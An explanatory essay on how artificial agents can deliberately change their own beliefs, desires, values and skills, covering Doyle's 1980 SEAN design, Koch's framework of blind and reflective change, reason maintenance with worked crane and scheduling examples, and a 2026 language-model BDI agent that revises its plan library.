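# How an artificial agent can deliberately change its own beliefs, desires and skills

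## What it means for an agent to change itself on purpose

An agent changes itself on purpose when it examines its own beliefs, desires, values or skills, finds something wrong with one of them, forms an intention to change it and carries that intention out. An agent here is anything that represents its situation and acts on it, whether a person, a robot or a program. People do this when they drop a prejudice, take a class to learn a skill or set out to stop smoking. Computer scientists have long wanted programs to do it too.

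*A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection*, Doyle's (1980) doctoral thesis at MIT, gives the example of a man who believes that a door is open, tries to walk through it and hurts his nose. Either he hallucinated the attempt and the pain, or the door is shut. He concludes that the door is shut and gives up his belief. A mismatch between a belief and the world prompted this change. There can also be a mismatch between a person's state and his standards. In another of Doyle's examples, someone infers from his bad singing that he is a terrible person, and the inference makes him unhappy, though he wants to be happy. He can give up either the inference or the desire, and the mismatch alone does not determine which. Doyle held that in most such cases the person realises that something needs to change, decides to change it, forms an intention to do so, and acts on the intention.

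In the thesis, an agent adapts by changing itself or its surroundings. The narrator, a prehistoric farmer, moves south as the years grow colder. When the land turns barren, he trains himself to watch for rare chances to find food. When dangerous beasts overrun the plains, he does both, moving to a cliff and learning to climb. An agent can't always change its surroundings. Doyle concluded that an intelligent machine should be able to change any of its own facts and procedures, including those its builders put in, and he designed a program along these lines.

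### What there is to change

A belief represents how things are, rightly or wrongly. A desire favours some outcome, even if the agent never acts on it. A person can want for thirty years to live by the sea and never look at a house there. An intention also involves commitment, because it persists over time and the agent builds further plans around it. The philosopher Michael Bratman used this commitment to distinguish intentions from desires. Someone who intends to move to the coast in May gives notice on their flat and turns down an inland job that starts in June. Beliefs, desires, intentions and values are all attitudes, and an intention to change is directed at one of the agent's own attitudes or skills.

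Values are harder to define. A value is a lasting view about what matters, and it shows in what an agent counts as a reason and which reasons it lets override others. Doyle built values into his design as policies, which are standing intentions to count certain things as reasons when deciding. For instance, a policy of politeness gives the agent a reason to hold a door for the person behind.

A skill is a procedure the agent can carry out, together with a description of when the procedure is useful and what it does. Part of the description may take the form "if P holds before the action, Q holds after it". Without such a description, an agent could run the procedure and get a bad result without being able to tell that the procedure had failed.

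### Blind and reflective change

The man could lose his belief about the door in other ways. A head injury might wipe it out, in which case something outside his own thinking has changed him. Far more often, a person sees that a door is shut and stops believing it is open, without thinking about beliefs at all. In Doyle's sequence, however, the man has to represent the belief as one of his beliefs, judge it to be at fault and get rid of it for that reason. Doyle's example is slightly awkward, since most people with a sore nose would change the belief immediately, without deciding to. The claim that realising and deciding come first "in most cases" looks too strong for beliefs about what people see and feel. It is more plausible for the unhappy singer, or for an adult who signs up for a course.

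*What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers a vocabulary for these differences that applies to both people and machines. A change is blind when a mechanism inside the system alters part of it and no representation of that part or of the mechanism helps cause the change. When the system's representation of itself does help cause the change, Koch calls the change reflexive, which means the same here as the more common word "reflective". A system can also represent a part of itself without being able to change it. For example, a complete map of the connections in a person's brain would not give her the ability to adjust any of them.

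Internal access (what a system represents about itself) is distinct from internal control (what it can alter in itself). Both also differ from what an outsider can inspect and alter. For example, an engineer may open and edit a configuration file that the program running from it cannot read.

Feedback alone is not reflection either. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate this with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces fake images, say of faces, and a second tries to spot the fakes. Each network improves in response to the other, but neither forms any account of what it is doing.

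Computer scientists had worked out a similar requirement in the 1980s, which they called computational reflection. Smith (1984), in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp*, required a reflective system to have an account of itself, a two-way causal connection between that account and the system, and a vantage point far enough back to see itself whole but close enough to see the details. For example, a canoeist who capsizes and swims ashore to work out what went wrong needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, and her new understanding has to change how she paddles. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, defined a reflective system as one that is "about itself in a causally connected way", as in a robot-arm controller where pushing the arm updates the stored position and editing the stored position moves the arm.

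Maes concluded that such a system always represents itself accurately. Maes's journal version, *Computational reflection*, limits the claim to aspects of the system, because every representation leaves something out and some kernel must stay fixed for the system to keep running. People would fail to meet even this limited requirement, since they are often wrong about themselves. Koch requires only that the self-representation help cause the change, so it may be partial and mistaken. Under that weaker requirement, a man who misreads his own motives can still change himself reflectively, though he may change the wrong thing.

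### Rules, mechanisms and standards

To say what a change reaches, Koch divides a system into rules, mechanisms and criteria. A rule is any fairly stable structure that constrains a class of operations, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or a number inside a neural network, and nobody need have written it down. A mechanism transforms rules. A criterion, or evaluation standard, selects or judges the transformations. A single step of change then looks like this:

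R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W)

The mechanism M produces a new rule from the old rule R, given the evaluation standard N and the relevant state of the world W.

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's classic 1972 model of animal learning fits this form. V is the strength of an animal's association between a bell and food. After each pairing, V changes by αβ(λ − V), where λ is the greatest strength the food can support and α and β set the speed of learning. With λ at 1 and αβ at 0.2, V climbs from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36, then to 0.488. V is the rule, and the equation is the mechanism, which stays the same however much V changes.

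Koch sorts changes into four regimes according to the deepest part they reach:

- In the fixed regime the system acts and nothing in its organisation changes. A hand jerking back from a hot stove is an example, though only over a second or so, because spinal reflexes can change with conditioning over longer periods.
- In the local regime a low-level rule changes while the mechanism and the standard hold still, as V does in the learning model.
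- In the structural regime the change reaches a higher rule that controls other rules, or a mechanism of change.
- In the evaluative regime the standard itself changes.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test shows several of these levels in one task. Psychologists ask people to sort cards without telling them the rule, and later switch the rule without warning. Placing a card is an action. "Sort by colour" is a control rule, and replacing it with "sort by shape" is a structural change. The strategy of looking for a new rule after repeated failures is at a higher level, and a person might revise that as well. Some patients with frontal lobe damage keep sorting by the old rule, but psychologists cannot tell from these errors alone which level has failed.

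Koch suggests a transfer test for telling local from structural change, in which the system is given several new tasks. If only a local rule has changed, the system should learn them much as it did before. A structural change, meaning a change in how the system learns, should alter its learning across all of them.

How deep a change goes is independent of how much the agent reflects on it. A system can alter its own way of learning without reflection, and a person can reflect hard on something trivial, as the man at the door does. By Koch's definitions, he may have changed only his momentary state and not his organisation, because a belief about one door hardly constrains a class of operations. In contrast, metacognitive therapists try to get patients to revise the belief "Worrying protects me", which governs how a person handles a whole range of thoughts. Revising it is a structural change.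 It would be an evaluative change only if the patient had been using the belief as a standard for choosing among other changes.

Koch finds no uncontroversial example of the evaluative regime among current artificial systems and treats the regime as a research hypothesis for humans as well. Engineers who train a language model on people's ratings of its answers change what it tends to produce, but they choose the ratings and the reward, so the standard comes from outside the model. It is also unclear how an agent could judge a change to the standard it uses for judging.

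### Where the agent ends

Whether an agent changed itself depends on where one draws the line around it. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, shows how much turns on this. A network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, written θ. A loss function L measures how badly the network does on its training examples. At each step a program called the optimizer uses the slope of the loss, ∇L, to find the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and it moves them a little way in the opposite direction:

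θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

The step size is η. In the terms above, the weights are rules, the optimizer is a mechanism and the loss function is the evaluation standard.

If the system includes only the network, the optimizer that changes its weights is external, so the network does not modify itself. If the system also includes the optimizer, it does modify itself, locally. Koch still counts this as blind, because the system can update its weights without representing them as its own or recognizing that an update is under way.

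If the system is widened further to include the engineers who study the network's errors and choose a new loss function, then by the same definitions it modifies itself reflectively, but the engineers do all the reflecting. Koch warns that widening the boundary in this way changes which system is being discussed and gives the original network no new power. Lewis and Sarkadi make a similar point about tools that explain a trained network's outputs after the fact. They allow that this might be called reflection, but note that typically people do it rather than the system.

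The boundary also matters for claims about language models. When a user corrects an ordinary model during a conversation, its later answers may improve even though its weights do not change. The correction changes the text the model is working from and, as a result, its temporary internal state. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but someone else usually runs the training pipeline. The claim that "the model improved itself" is therefore ambiguous unless the speaker specifies which system "the model" refers to.

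### Crossed opacities

People and machines may also differ in which parts of themselves they can know. People can usually say something about their goals, commitments and strategies, but almost nothing about how they recognise a face or produce a grammatical sentence. Designers can often inspect the operations of current AI systems by reading the weights, the code and the loss function, but this does not show that the systems represent any of it to themselves. Koch calls this pattern crossed opacities and presents it as a hypothesis, without new experiments to support it.

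The human half has better support, although people partly reconstruct what they say about their own strategies. Koch cites Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people sometimes invent explanations for their judgments afterwards, and a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues in which participants gave reasons for choices they had not made. The machine half rests mostly on a lack of evidence for self-representation, which is weaker than evidence that it is absent. "Open to inspection" also needs qualifying, because an engineer can print out every weight in a network and still understand little about why it gave a particular answer. Lewis and Sarkadi describe such networks as largely black boxes.

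A fair test would compare what a person represents about herself with what a machine represents about itself, rather than with an engineer's view of the machine. The test would also have to check separately what the system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation plays any part in the change.

### Five questions for every case

Koch recommends asking the same four questions about every system, covering the target of a change, its mechanism, its standard, and what the system can represent and control. Doyle's sequence also includes what set the change off and whether anyone decided on it. This is added here as a fifth question, because a mechanism can have a target and a standard and run for years without any decision to change. The five questions are answered here for the man at the door and for a network in training, counting only the network itself as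 the system.

| Question | The man at the door | A network in training |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent see of itself? | His belief that the door is open | Nothing that the training method relies on |
| What prompts the change? | A failed attempt to walk through, and a sore nose | The loss on the training examples |
| Who forms the intention? | The man, if he stops to decide at all | The engineers who set up the training |
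| What changes? | One belief | The weights |
| What judges the result? | How well the new belief fits what he finds at the door | The loss function the engineers chose |

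## A 1980 design for a program that decides to change itself

Doyle called his program SEAN. Its design treats reasoning as a kind of action, so SEAN would decide which inference to draw next the same way it would decide which door to walk through. It would also use this method to decide whether to replace one of its own beliefs or habits.

### Why every part should be open to change

To adapt well, whether by changing its surroundings or itself, an agent has to think, including about how to think. Doyle gives the example of a prehistoric farmer who learns this while planning a house. He and his sons work on choosing the clay before he asks where to build. The best site turns out to be a flood plain, where adobe is useless and a thatched hut would do. His facts about clay were right, but he should have chosen the site before the material.

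When an agent can't control its surroundings or change the relevant part of itself, it has to accept injury. A designer can't foresee which parts a new situation will require the agent to change, which is a good reason to let it change as many as possible. That doesn't mean every part will need to change, and some changes would be disastrous. Doyle also wanted intelligent machines to start with built-in values, so that they would not "lightly change themselves into non-existence". But the machine can change those values too, so they can discourage a reckless change only while it still holds them.

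Most AI programs of the 1970s could not change themselves in this way. Doyle blamed designers for not giving programs access to the information that controlled their reasoning, though he admitted that he was arguing against a strawman. He mentioned robot bank robbers, written in the AI language PLANNER, that would trip over a pot of gold on the way to the bank and still go on to rob it. The robots had no access to their reason for going, so they could not detect that the trip had become pointless.

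### How SEAN represents itself

SEAN's concepts, beliefs, desires, intentions and plans are all written as statements in one logical language. A concept such as "horse" is a named set of axioms, and one concept can refer to another by name, as in the statement that a horse is a kind of animal. The whole program is also a concept, named ME, that contains all the others. SEAN can therefore hold a belief about itself, for instance that a new claim is consistent with everything else it believes, and reason from it as it would from a belief about horses.

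Every attitude comes with reasons. Doyle used this word unusually, to mean the record of an inference rather than the belief it started from. Suppose SEAN infers from the rain that the street is wet. Its reason for believing the street is wet is the record of that inference, and this reason is valid only while SEAN believes that it is raining. An attitude with no valid reason drops out of SEAN's current state of mind but stays on file as a potential attitude. A component called the reason maintenance system does this bookkeeping.

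Reasons are also defeasible, meaning that a further reason can defeat them. If SEAN learns that someone has put an awning over the street, it can defeat the inference from rain to wetness without giving up its belief about the rain. If the awning later blows away, SEAN can defeat the defeating reason too. SEAN holds each attitude only because of some reason, so it can give up any attitude by defeating all the reasons for it.

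SEAN also records its actions, and its beliefs about their effects depend on those records. If it decides that it only hallucinated an action, it can discard the record, which also removes the beliefs that depended on it. This is one of the two ways the man with the sore nose could resolve his problem.

This self-knowledge has gaps. Most of the computation takes place in primitives, which are ready-made procedures that SEAN runs without forming an intention for each step. A primitive for moving a block might first clear another block out of the way without recording it. If someone later asked about the second block, SEAN would find no memory of moving it, though with enough information about the primitive it could say that it might have moved the block unconsciously. Reasons also carry no dates, and Doyle had no general method for working out what SEAN had believed at an earlier time.

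### Desires, intentions and policies

Doyle dropped the word "goal", which AI researchers usually used to describe programs, because it covered both desires and intentions. A desire is for some condition to hold, however that comes about. An intention requires the agent to act, and a failed attempt can still partly satisfy it. Only desires vary in strength, though an agent may have a further intention to carry out one intention before another.

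The distinction matters for self-change because an agent that reviews what it has done needs to know which effects it wanted and which it meant to bring about. Someone who goes to the kitchen to make coffee might produce all four combinations:

- He desired and intended the coffee.
- He intended to check the stove for the fifth time but had no desire to, which is a compulsion.
- He desired to find his lost keys and came across them without intending to, which is luck that he might turn into a method.
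- He neither desired nor intended to burn his hand, which is a mistake to avoid next time.

Doyle conceded that few of the plans in his thesis make much use of the distinction.

A policy is an intention that applies if or whenever some condition holds. His example is "I intend to visit George whenever I am in New York." When the agent is in New York, this policy gives it the option of visiting George and a reason to do so, which other reasons may defeat on some days and not others. A preference is likewise an intention to count reasons for one option against reasons for another. Policies can also be temporary. A plan for cooking with grease might include a policy of reaching for the fire extinguisher instead of water if the grease catches fire, which lapses when the cooking ends.

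SEAN's values therefore consist of statements about which reasons override which others, and in what circumstances. Doyle rejected the usual method of scoring every consideration and adding up the scores. He argued that moral, economic and aesthetic reasons often have no common scale, and that a program that forces them onto one makes arbitrary judgments without revealing them.

He also thought that fixed numbers handled context badly, and gave a medical example. A swollen face suggests that the body is retaining sodium, and sodium retention suggests cirrhosis of the liver, but a swollen face counts against cirrhosis. MYCIN, a medical program of the time, gave each rule a fixed strength, so it could not cancel the second step for a patient with a swollen face. Defeasible reasons allow that step to be cancelled. This objection is weaker than the one about values, because later probabilistic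 methods let the probability of a disease depend on all the symptoms together.

### The cycle of reflecting and acting

SEAN runs by repeating a short cycle:

1. It looks over its desires and decides whether to form new intentions from them.
2. It chooses an intention that it can act on now.
3. It chooses a procedure for carrying out that intention from its library.
4. It runs the procedure if it is a primitive. If it is a plan, SEAN adds the plan's desires, intentions, assumptions and policies to its current state of mind.
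5. It starts again.

The most careful version of this cycle, which Doyle called TORPID, is a plan in the library, so SEAN can inspect how it decides what to do, just as it can inspect a plan for serving dinner. Because a plan cannot run itself, a short Lisp program called MICRO-TORPID starts it with the usual choices already made. This program is the part of SEAN closest to the fixed kernel that Maes later thought every reflective system needed, although in principle SEAN could revise its primitives as well. In ordinary circumstances, SEAN could switch to a faster interpreter that keeps fewer records.

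When a choice needs deliberation, SEAN looks for policies that bear on it and applies them one at a time. Each policy may add an option, or a reason for or against an option. SEAN then looks for policies that bear on the new reasons, since these policies may defeat them. Between steps, it decides whether to continue, settle on an option, put the decision off or drop it.

An option is acceptable if SEAN has a valid reason for it and none against it. But the first option to come up may pass this test only because SEAN has not yet looked for objections. Alfred P. Sloan, who ran General Motors, would not let his executives adopt a plan just because they all agreed on it if nobody had argued about it first. Doyle proposed a similar rule, under which an option must have faced a valid objection that SEAN has since defeated. If all the options still have valid reasons on both sides when time runs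 out, SEAN picks one at random.

Doyle argued that such a program would eventually stop finding reasons about reasons, because each further policy applies to a longer argument than the last and SEAN has only finitely many policies. He admitted that this "proof", as he called it in quotation marks, had holes.

### Robbie at the door

Doyle illustrates the method with Robbie, a robot about to open a door when a woman approaches. Robbie has a policy of stopping to consider approaching objects, since they may be food or dangers. He thinks of holding the door for her, and one of his original policies, that a gentleman holds the door for a lady, gives him a reason to do it. But chivalry has gone out of favour since his builders programmed him, and he has learned a policy against acting on it, which defeats his only reason. He keeps looking and finds a policy of being polite to people in general,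 so he holds the door.

| Reason | What it supports or opposes | Valid at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| Chivalry | Supports holding the door | No |
| Chivalry insults a modern woman | Opposes acting out of chivalry | Yes |
| General politeness | Supports holding the door | Yes |

The insult counts against one reason for holding the door, but not against holding the door itself. If it had counted against the act, Robbie would have faced a conflict between being polite and avoiding offence. A scheme that added up points for and against holding the door would obscure the difference between these two situations.

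In a variation, Robbie travels back to the early twentieth century. There he has a reason to set the modern objection aside, so the chivalrous reason is valid again and he can act on that reason alone. He also has to decide how to hold the door. By default, he goes through first and holds it just long enough for the next person to take it. But he recognises the woman as a friend he has not seen for a while, so he has a reason to let her pass first and say hello, which overrides the default.

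The example does not quite follow the stricter rule for ending a deliberation. Nobody raises a reason against holding the door itself, so by that rule Robbie should still be deliberating. Doyle lets him decide by the simpler test and elsewhere admits that the stricter rule needs work.

Robbie also keeps his old value after his outlook changes. Whenever a woman approaches a door, the chivalry policy still supplies a reason, and the newer policy defeats it. Robbie "learned" the newer policy, but Doyle does not explain how.

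### From reflection to a changed mind

To change itself, SEAN uses the same deliberation on its own attitudes. Doyle's recipe has five steps:

1. While deciding what to do, SEAN reflects on its current attitudes and infers something about them, for example that two beliefs conflict or that it has no procedure for installing light bulbs.
2. A policy turns this finding into a reason for change.
3. SEAN deliberates about which changes would help and which of them to make.
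4. It forms an intention to make the change, or a whole plan if the change is complicated.
5. It carries out the intention through its normal cycle, usually by adding or defeating reasons or by rewriting a plan. It may also experiment, or ask the user for help.

The policies in the second step share a general form. If S is the set of attitudes that SEAN holds now, P a property of that set and C a possible change, the form is:

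if P(S), then PRO(C)

PRO(C) means that SEAN now has a reason to make change C. As with Robbie's reason to be chivalrous, a better reason can override it. A robot with no procedure for installing light bulbs has a reason to learn one, but it may have a better reason to finish its current job first.

SEAN's attitudes keep changing while it deliberates, so P may no longer be true by the time it acts. Doyle ignores this problem because he thinks deliberation rarely affects the properties in question. That is true in the light bulb example, since a robot won't acquire the missing procedure just by considering whether to learn it. The assumption is less safe for an agent reflecting on whether it deliberates too much.

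Doyle lists policies of this form for beliefs, concepts, desires, intentions, values and skills. They apply when, for example, beliefs contradict each other, desires bring only frustration, values clash or procedures fail. The policies for concepts are the simplest. If SEAN has thought once of a log across a stream and once of a log across a crevasse, it has a reason to form the concept "bridge". If it lists too many animals under a single heading to search them quickly, it has a reason to add "mammal", "fish" and "reptile".

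If people keep misunderstanding SEAN when it talks about elephants, it has a reason to find out what they mean by the word. One party may be thinking of a large African animal with a round face and big teeth that lives in rivers and upsets boats. The recipe might then continue with SEAN finding that it has been calling hippopotamuses elephants. It could try to persuade everyone else to do the same or change its own usage, and a policy of sharing a vocabulary with other speakers favours the second option. SEAN would then form an intention to rename the concept and carry it out. Its description of the animal may have been accurate all along. Doyle holds that a concept cannot be false, since otherwise "Pegasus" would be a mistake, so the standard here is agreement with other speakers.

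SEAN could have repaired such problems automatically, without forming any intention, but Doyle wanted the intention on record so that SEAN could explain the change and correct it later. SEAN could trace a bad change back to the decision behind it and the policies that favoured it, whereas an ordinary Lisp program rarely records why it changed a variable's value.

The program later reflects on the change and judges the result. Doyle describes being annoyed at having to wash his face again after shaving, so he started shaving before his shower. But his beard was stiff then, so he went back to shaving afterwards. He suggests that a program should review its recent actions in the same way, both when something goes wrong and at regular intervals, such as once a day.

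SEAN itself forms the intention to change, whereas engineers form it for a network in training. SEAN uses the policies it holds at the time to choose the change and to judge whether the result is satisfactory. Its builders would have written its first policies.

### What Doyle built and what he left open

Doyle had not built a complete working version of SEAN when he submitted the thesis. He had tested several simpler versions of the interpreter on small problems, and had tested the deliberation methods by using them in the interpreter. Programmers had used an earlier version of the reason maintenance system heavily, but he had not fully implemented the new one. Some of the techniques for self-change had been tested, some had not, and others came from other people's programs. He blamed the unfinished work on a lack of time, his own confusion about how to build the database, and inadequate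 computers. Programs he had written in this style could take a quarter of an hour of processor time on a trivial problem and use up all the memory the machine could address.

He guessed that recording so much information would take around a hundred times the space of a traditional program, and called the figure off-hand and possibly pessimistic. He thought the extra space was justified, because traditional programs threw away information that could have saved them from fruitless searches. For example, if a search takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a program with good records takes 100n, the search is faster at n = 5 (32 steps against 500), about level at n = 10 (1,024 against 1,000), and far slower at n = 30 (over a billion against 3,000).

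This reasoning is sound if the records eliminate the search, but Doyle did not have a complete SEAN with which to show that they would. SEAN also has to search for relevant policies and procedures, and he acknowledged that the right procedure could be very hard to find. He expected to need machines a thousand times larger. Computers passed that size long ago, so hardware is no longer the main obstacle. He also lacked a large body of facts and know-how about any subject except the program itself.

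The chapter on self-change is the least developed. Doyle called most of it "exceedingly vague", offered it as hints for future research and encouraged casual readers to skip it. He lists motives for changing values but gives no method for choosing new ones. SEAN could adopt or drop a value by creating or defeating a policy, but it has no way to decide which policies to create or defeat. This gap is large because policies govern every other change in the design.

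### Rational self-government

Doyle's *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988) restated the idea in more general and mathematical terms. People choose how they think as well as what they do. For example, they read about a film partly to find out whether the people they identify with like it, and so whether they should like it too. In what he calls rational self-government, an agent decides how to change its beliefs, preferences and plans by considering the consequences of holding different ones.

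At each moment the agent is in a state S, the set of attitudes it holds. S is a subset of D, the set of all attitudes it might hold. A possible world combines a state of the agent with a state of its surroundings, and a proposition is a set of possible worlds. The agent can therefore have attitudes about its own attitudes. For example, "I like this film" is the set of worlds in which the agent's state includes liking the film, and the agent can believe, desire or intend this proposition like any other. Doyle allows the agent to change any belief, desire or intention, and notes that philosophers and economists usually treat beliefs and preferences as fixed or slow to change.

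The ideal agent picks the change with the highest expected utility. For a change c with possible outcomes o, this is:

EU(c) = Σ p(o | c) u(o)

Here p(o | c) is the probability of outcome o if the agent makes change c, and u(o) is how good the agent considers that outcome. Suppose a man's friends love a film that he doesn't enjoy. Staying as he is has a utility of 2. If he tries to like the film, he has a 60% chance of succeeding, with a utility of 5, and a 40% chance of embarrassing himself, with a utility of 0. Trying has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 3, which is more than 2, so he should try. These utilities come from his present preferences, which the change may alter.

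Real agents cannot consider every possible change. Doyle therefore lets an agent choose "laws of thought" that govern its automatic reasoning, so it doesn't have to deliberate about each step. He calls self-government within these restrictions "constitutional". An agent may also have conflicting attitudes and choose a subset of them to act on. The theory therefore allows for conflict, but its ideal of maximising expected utility departs somewhat from the 1980 design, because it puts all outcomes on a single scale, which SEAN was meant to avoid. The 1988 report clarifies what SEAN was supposed to do, but it doesn't bring a working version closer because it sets aside most questions of implementation.

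### An agent built on a language model

Programs with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, called BDI agents, became a distinct field in the late 1980s and 1990s. A language model can now supply much of the general knowledge that SEAN lacked. In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026) put such a model inside a BDI cycle to make it more reliable over long tasks. If nothing catches its mistakes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete 30 steps without an error only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

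One test question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent extracts beliefs and a desire from the question, turns the desire into an intention and specifies when the intention will count as fulfilled. It then looks for a suitable plan in its library or writes a new one. The plans use general names such as "numerator", so the same plan could work out how long a snail needs to cross the Sahara. The agent carries out the steps, and a separate check tests each result.

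The agent also revises its own skills. After every three intentions, by default, the language model reviews what happened and how often each plan has succeeded or failed, then keeps, refines or removes each plan. The new library carries over to later sessions. This part is implemented, but the engineers fixed the schedule, and the agent does not form an intention to change anything. The word "self-aware" in the title also has a narrow meaning. The prompts describe how later stages will use the model's output, so the model has a description of part of the system but nothing like SEAN's record of its own attitudes and reasons.

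Lawton and colleagues tested the agent with Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 53 of the easiest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires searching the web, using files and calculating. People get about 95% of these questions right. With three attempts at each question and revisions to the plans after wrong answers, the agent got 7 right (13.2%), 6 of them on the first attempt. A new run that started with the resulting 52 plans got 5 right (9.4%), the same as a run that started with no plans.

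The revised plans therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy, and one extra correct answer after two more rounds could easily be luck. They did help with the Kipchoge question. Without them the agent looked up the speed of light instead of his running pace, but with them it found the right quantities and answered 16.95, which was marked wrong because the expected answer was 17. The researchers attributed most failures to poor web searches and a tendency not to open files. They tested only one model, so the results don't show how the design would perform with a stronger one.

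| Part | SEAN in 1980 | The agent of Lawton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of choosing and acting | Simpler versions, tested on small problems | Built and tested |
| Reasons for beliefs | Earlier version in use, new one incomplete | Labels for sources; fuller records and conflict resolution planned |
| Policies | Early version, tested in the interpreter | Planned, as consistency checks |
| Revision of skills | Informal plans, modelled on an earlier program | Built, on a fixed schedule |
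| Revision of values | No method | Not among the planned parts |

The team also plans to add a filter that learns which intentions to pursue, and to require a person to approve what the agent does at certain points. The planned policy layer would check for consistency before the agent commits to an intention. SEAN's policies did more than this, because SEAN also used them to weigh one reason against another and as motives for changing itself.

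## Repairing a contradiction among beliefs, and choosing to believe

SEAN needs its policies most when its beliefs contradict each other, because it can nearly always remove the contradiction by giving up any one of several beliefs, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Doyle also wanted the program to be able to adopt a belief because holding it would be beneficial. He worked out the repair of contradictions in more detail than this kind of adoption, and logicians later developed a formal theory of such repairs. Adopting a belief for its benefits is more controversial, since many philosophers think nobody can do it directly.

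### How a belief stands or falls

SEAN's reason maintenance system labels a belief "in" if it has at least one valid reason and "out" if it has none. These labels don't mean true and false, since SEAN may have a reason to believe that it is raining, a reason to believe that it isn't, both or neither.

A typical reason consists of two lists of beliefs, and it is valid when everything on the first list is in and everything on the second is out. In Doyle's example, an office program that is scheduling a meeting assumes that the meeting is on Wednesday. The first list of its reason for this assumption is empty, and the second contains only the belief that the meeting is not on Wednesday, so the assumption stands until the program finds a reason against it. The program then infers that the meeting must start at 1 p.m., because regular commitments fill the rest of every Wednesday. But something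 else already occupies that hour, which gives the program a reason to believe that the meeting is not on Wednesday. That belief is now in, so the assumption that the meeting is on Wednesday goes out, and so does the conclusion that it starts at 1 p.m.

If someone cancels the other engagement, the reason against Wednesday is no longer valid and the program returns to its original beliefs. In the traditional approach, a program removed an assumption without recording a reason, and the assumption stayed out until the program specifically put it back.

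The reason maintenance system also has to prevent beliefs from being supported only by each other. Suppose a program knows that x + y = 4. It learns from one source that x = 1 and infers that y = 3. Later it learns from another source that y = 3 and infers that x = 1. If both sources turn out to be worthless, each belief still has the other as a reason. The system therefore accepts a belief only if it can trace a chain of reasons for it that never loops back to that belief. It finds no such chain for x = 1 or y = 3, so it drops both.

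### The crane

In another example, a program tries to lift a large object with a crane. It raises the crane and detects that the object has not moved. Doyle lists three explanations. The program may have imagined raising the crane, its senses may be wrong about the object, or the cable may have snapped although the program assumed that it would hold. He doesn't write out the reasons behind these beliefs, but in his system they might look like this:

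| Belief | Must be in | Must be out |
|---|---|---|
| The crane went up | The record of raising it | I only imagined raising it |
| The cable held | Nothing | The cable snapped |
| The load went up | The crane went up; the cable held | Nothing |
| The load is on the ground | The sensors report it there | The sensors are wrong |
| Contradiction | The load went up; the load is on the ground | Nothing |

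All five entries in the left-hand column are in, and the last one tells the program that it has a problem. To find the source, the program uses dependency-directed backtracking, a method that Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman introduced in 1977. It follows the reasons backwards from the contradiction until it reaches the assumptions, which are the beliefs that depend on something being out. "The load went up" leads back to the crane and the cable, and "The load is on the ground" leads back to the sensors. The program can defeat any of these assumptions by finding a reason for the belief in the right-hand column:

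| If the program accepts that | It gives up | It then believes that |
|---|---|---|
| It imagined raising the crane | The crane went up; the load went up | The cable is sound and the load is on the ground |
| The cable snapped | The cable held; the load went up | The crane went up without the load |
| The sensors are wrong | The load is on the ground | The load is in the air |

Beliefs that played no part in the contradiction stay as they are. The older method of chronological backtracking undoes the most recent choice first, whether or not it contributed to the contradiction. If the program had made ten unrelated yes-or-no choices after assuming that the cable would hold, it might work through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations before reconsidering that assumption.

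Backtracking only finds the candidates. To choose among them, SEAN would use policies for how firmly to hold its various beliefs. The choice depends partly on whether the program has acted or is still planning. If it had only been considering the lift, it could drop that step and plan a different one. Once it has tried the lift, it has to doubt its memory, its senses or something it assumed about the world.

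Doyle gives policies for other situations. When a robot moves a block, it should give up its belief about the block's old location and keep the belief about the new one. If it is planning a move that would make two blocks collide, it should give up the move instead of its belief about where the other block is. Similarly, a doctor might tell a patient to blame any chills on a new drug and not on the weather. The patient could then explain feeling cold when the thermometer reads 35°C and everyone else is sweating.

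Policies for the crane could work the same way. One might give a reason to believe the cable snapped if the load was close to the load limit. Another might count against an imagined action if the crane's motor used a lot of power. A third might count against a sensor fault if a second camera also showed the load on the ground. If all three apply, the snapped cable is the only explanation with a valid reason for it and none against. SEAN then forms an intention to accept this explanation and carries it out by adding a reason for "The cable snapped".

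This reason can depend on two beliefs, that the crane went up and that the load is on the ground. Suppose SEAN later discovers that both cameras had frozen before the lift. It gives up its belief that the load is on the ground, so its reason for thinking that the cable snapped is no longer valid. It goes back to assuming that the cable held and concludes that the load is in the air.

The existing program had no such policies and chose among possible revisions at random, though Doyle saw no overwhelming difficulty in adding them. Later, Doyle and Wellman criticised standard reason maintenance techniques for choosing revisions arbitrarily and for insisting on consistency everywhere. They thought a program should revise part of a large plan only if the expected benefit exceeded that of continuing with the original plan.

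### What prompts a repair

Doyle lists five situations, which he labels B1 to B5, in which SEAN has a reason to look for a mistake among its beliefs:

- **B1:** Someone tells SEAN a fact. It should try to explain the fact from what it already believes, or check for a conflict.
- **B2:** An action has different effects from those SEAN predicted, as with the crane. It should try to explain why the prediction failed.
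- **B3:** SEAN sometimes acts as though it believes something and sometimes as though it believes the opposite. It should work out which it believes and act on that belief consistently.
- **B4:** Two of its beliefs contradict each other. It should remove the contradiction.
- **B5:** Its reasons form a loop that it cannot satisfy. For example, a belief might have only one reason, which is valid only when that same belief is out. It should change the reasons so that it can satisfy them.

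B4 covers only pairs of beliefs, but three beliefs can be inconsistent even if every two of them are compatible. For example, SEAN might believe that the crane went up, that the cable held, and that the load stayed on the ground. It would notice the contradiction only after inferring from the first two beliefs that the load went up. If it never drew that inference, it could hold all three beliefs indefinitely.

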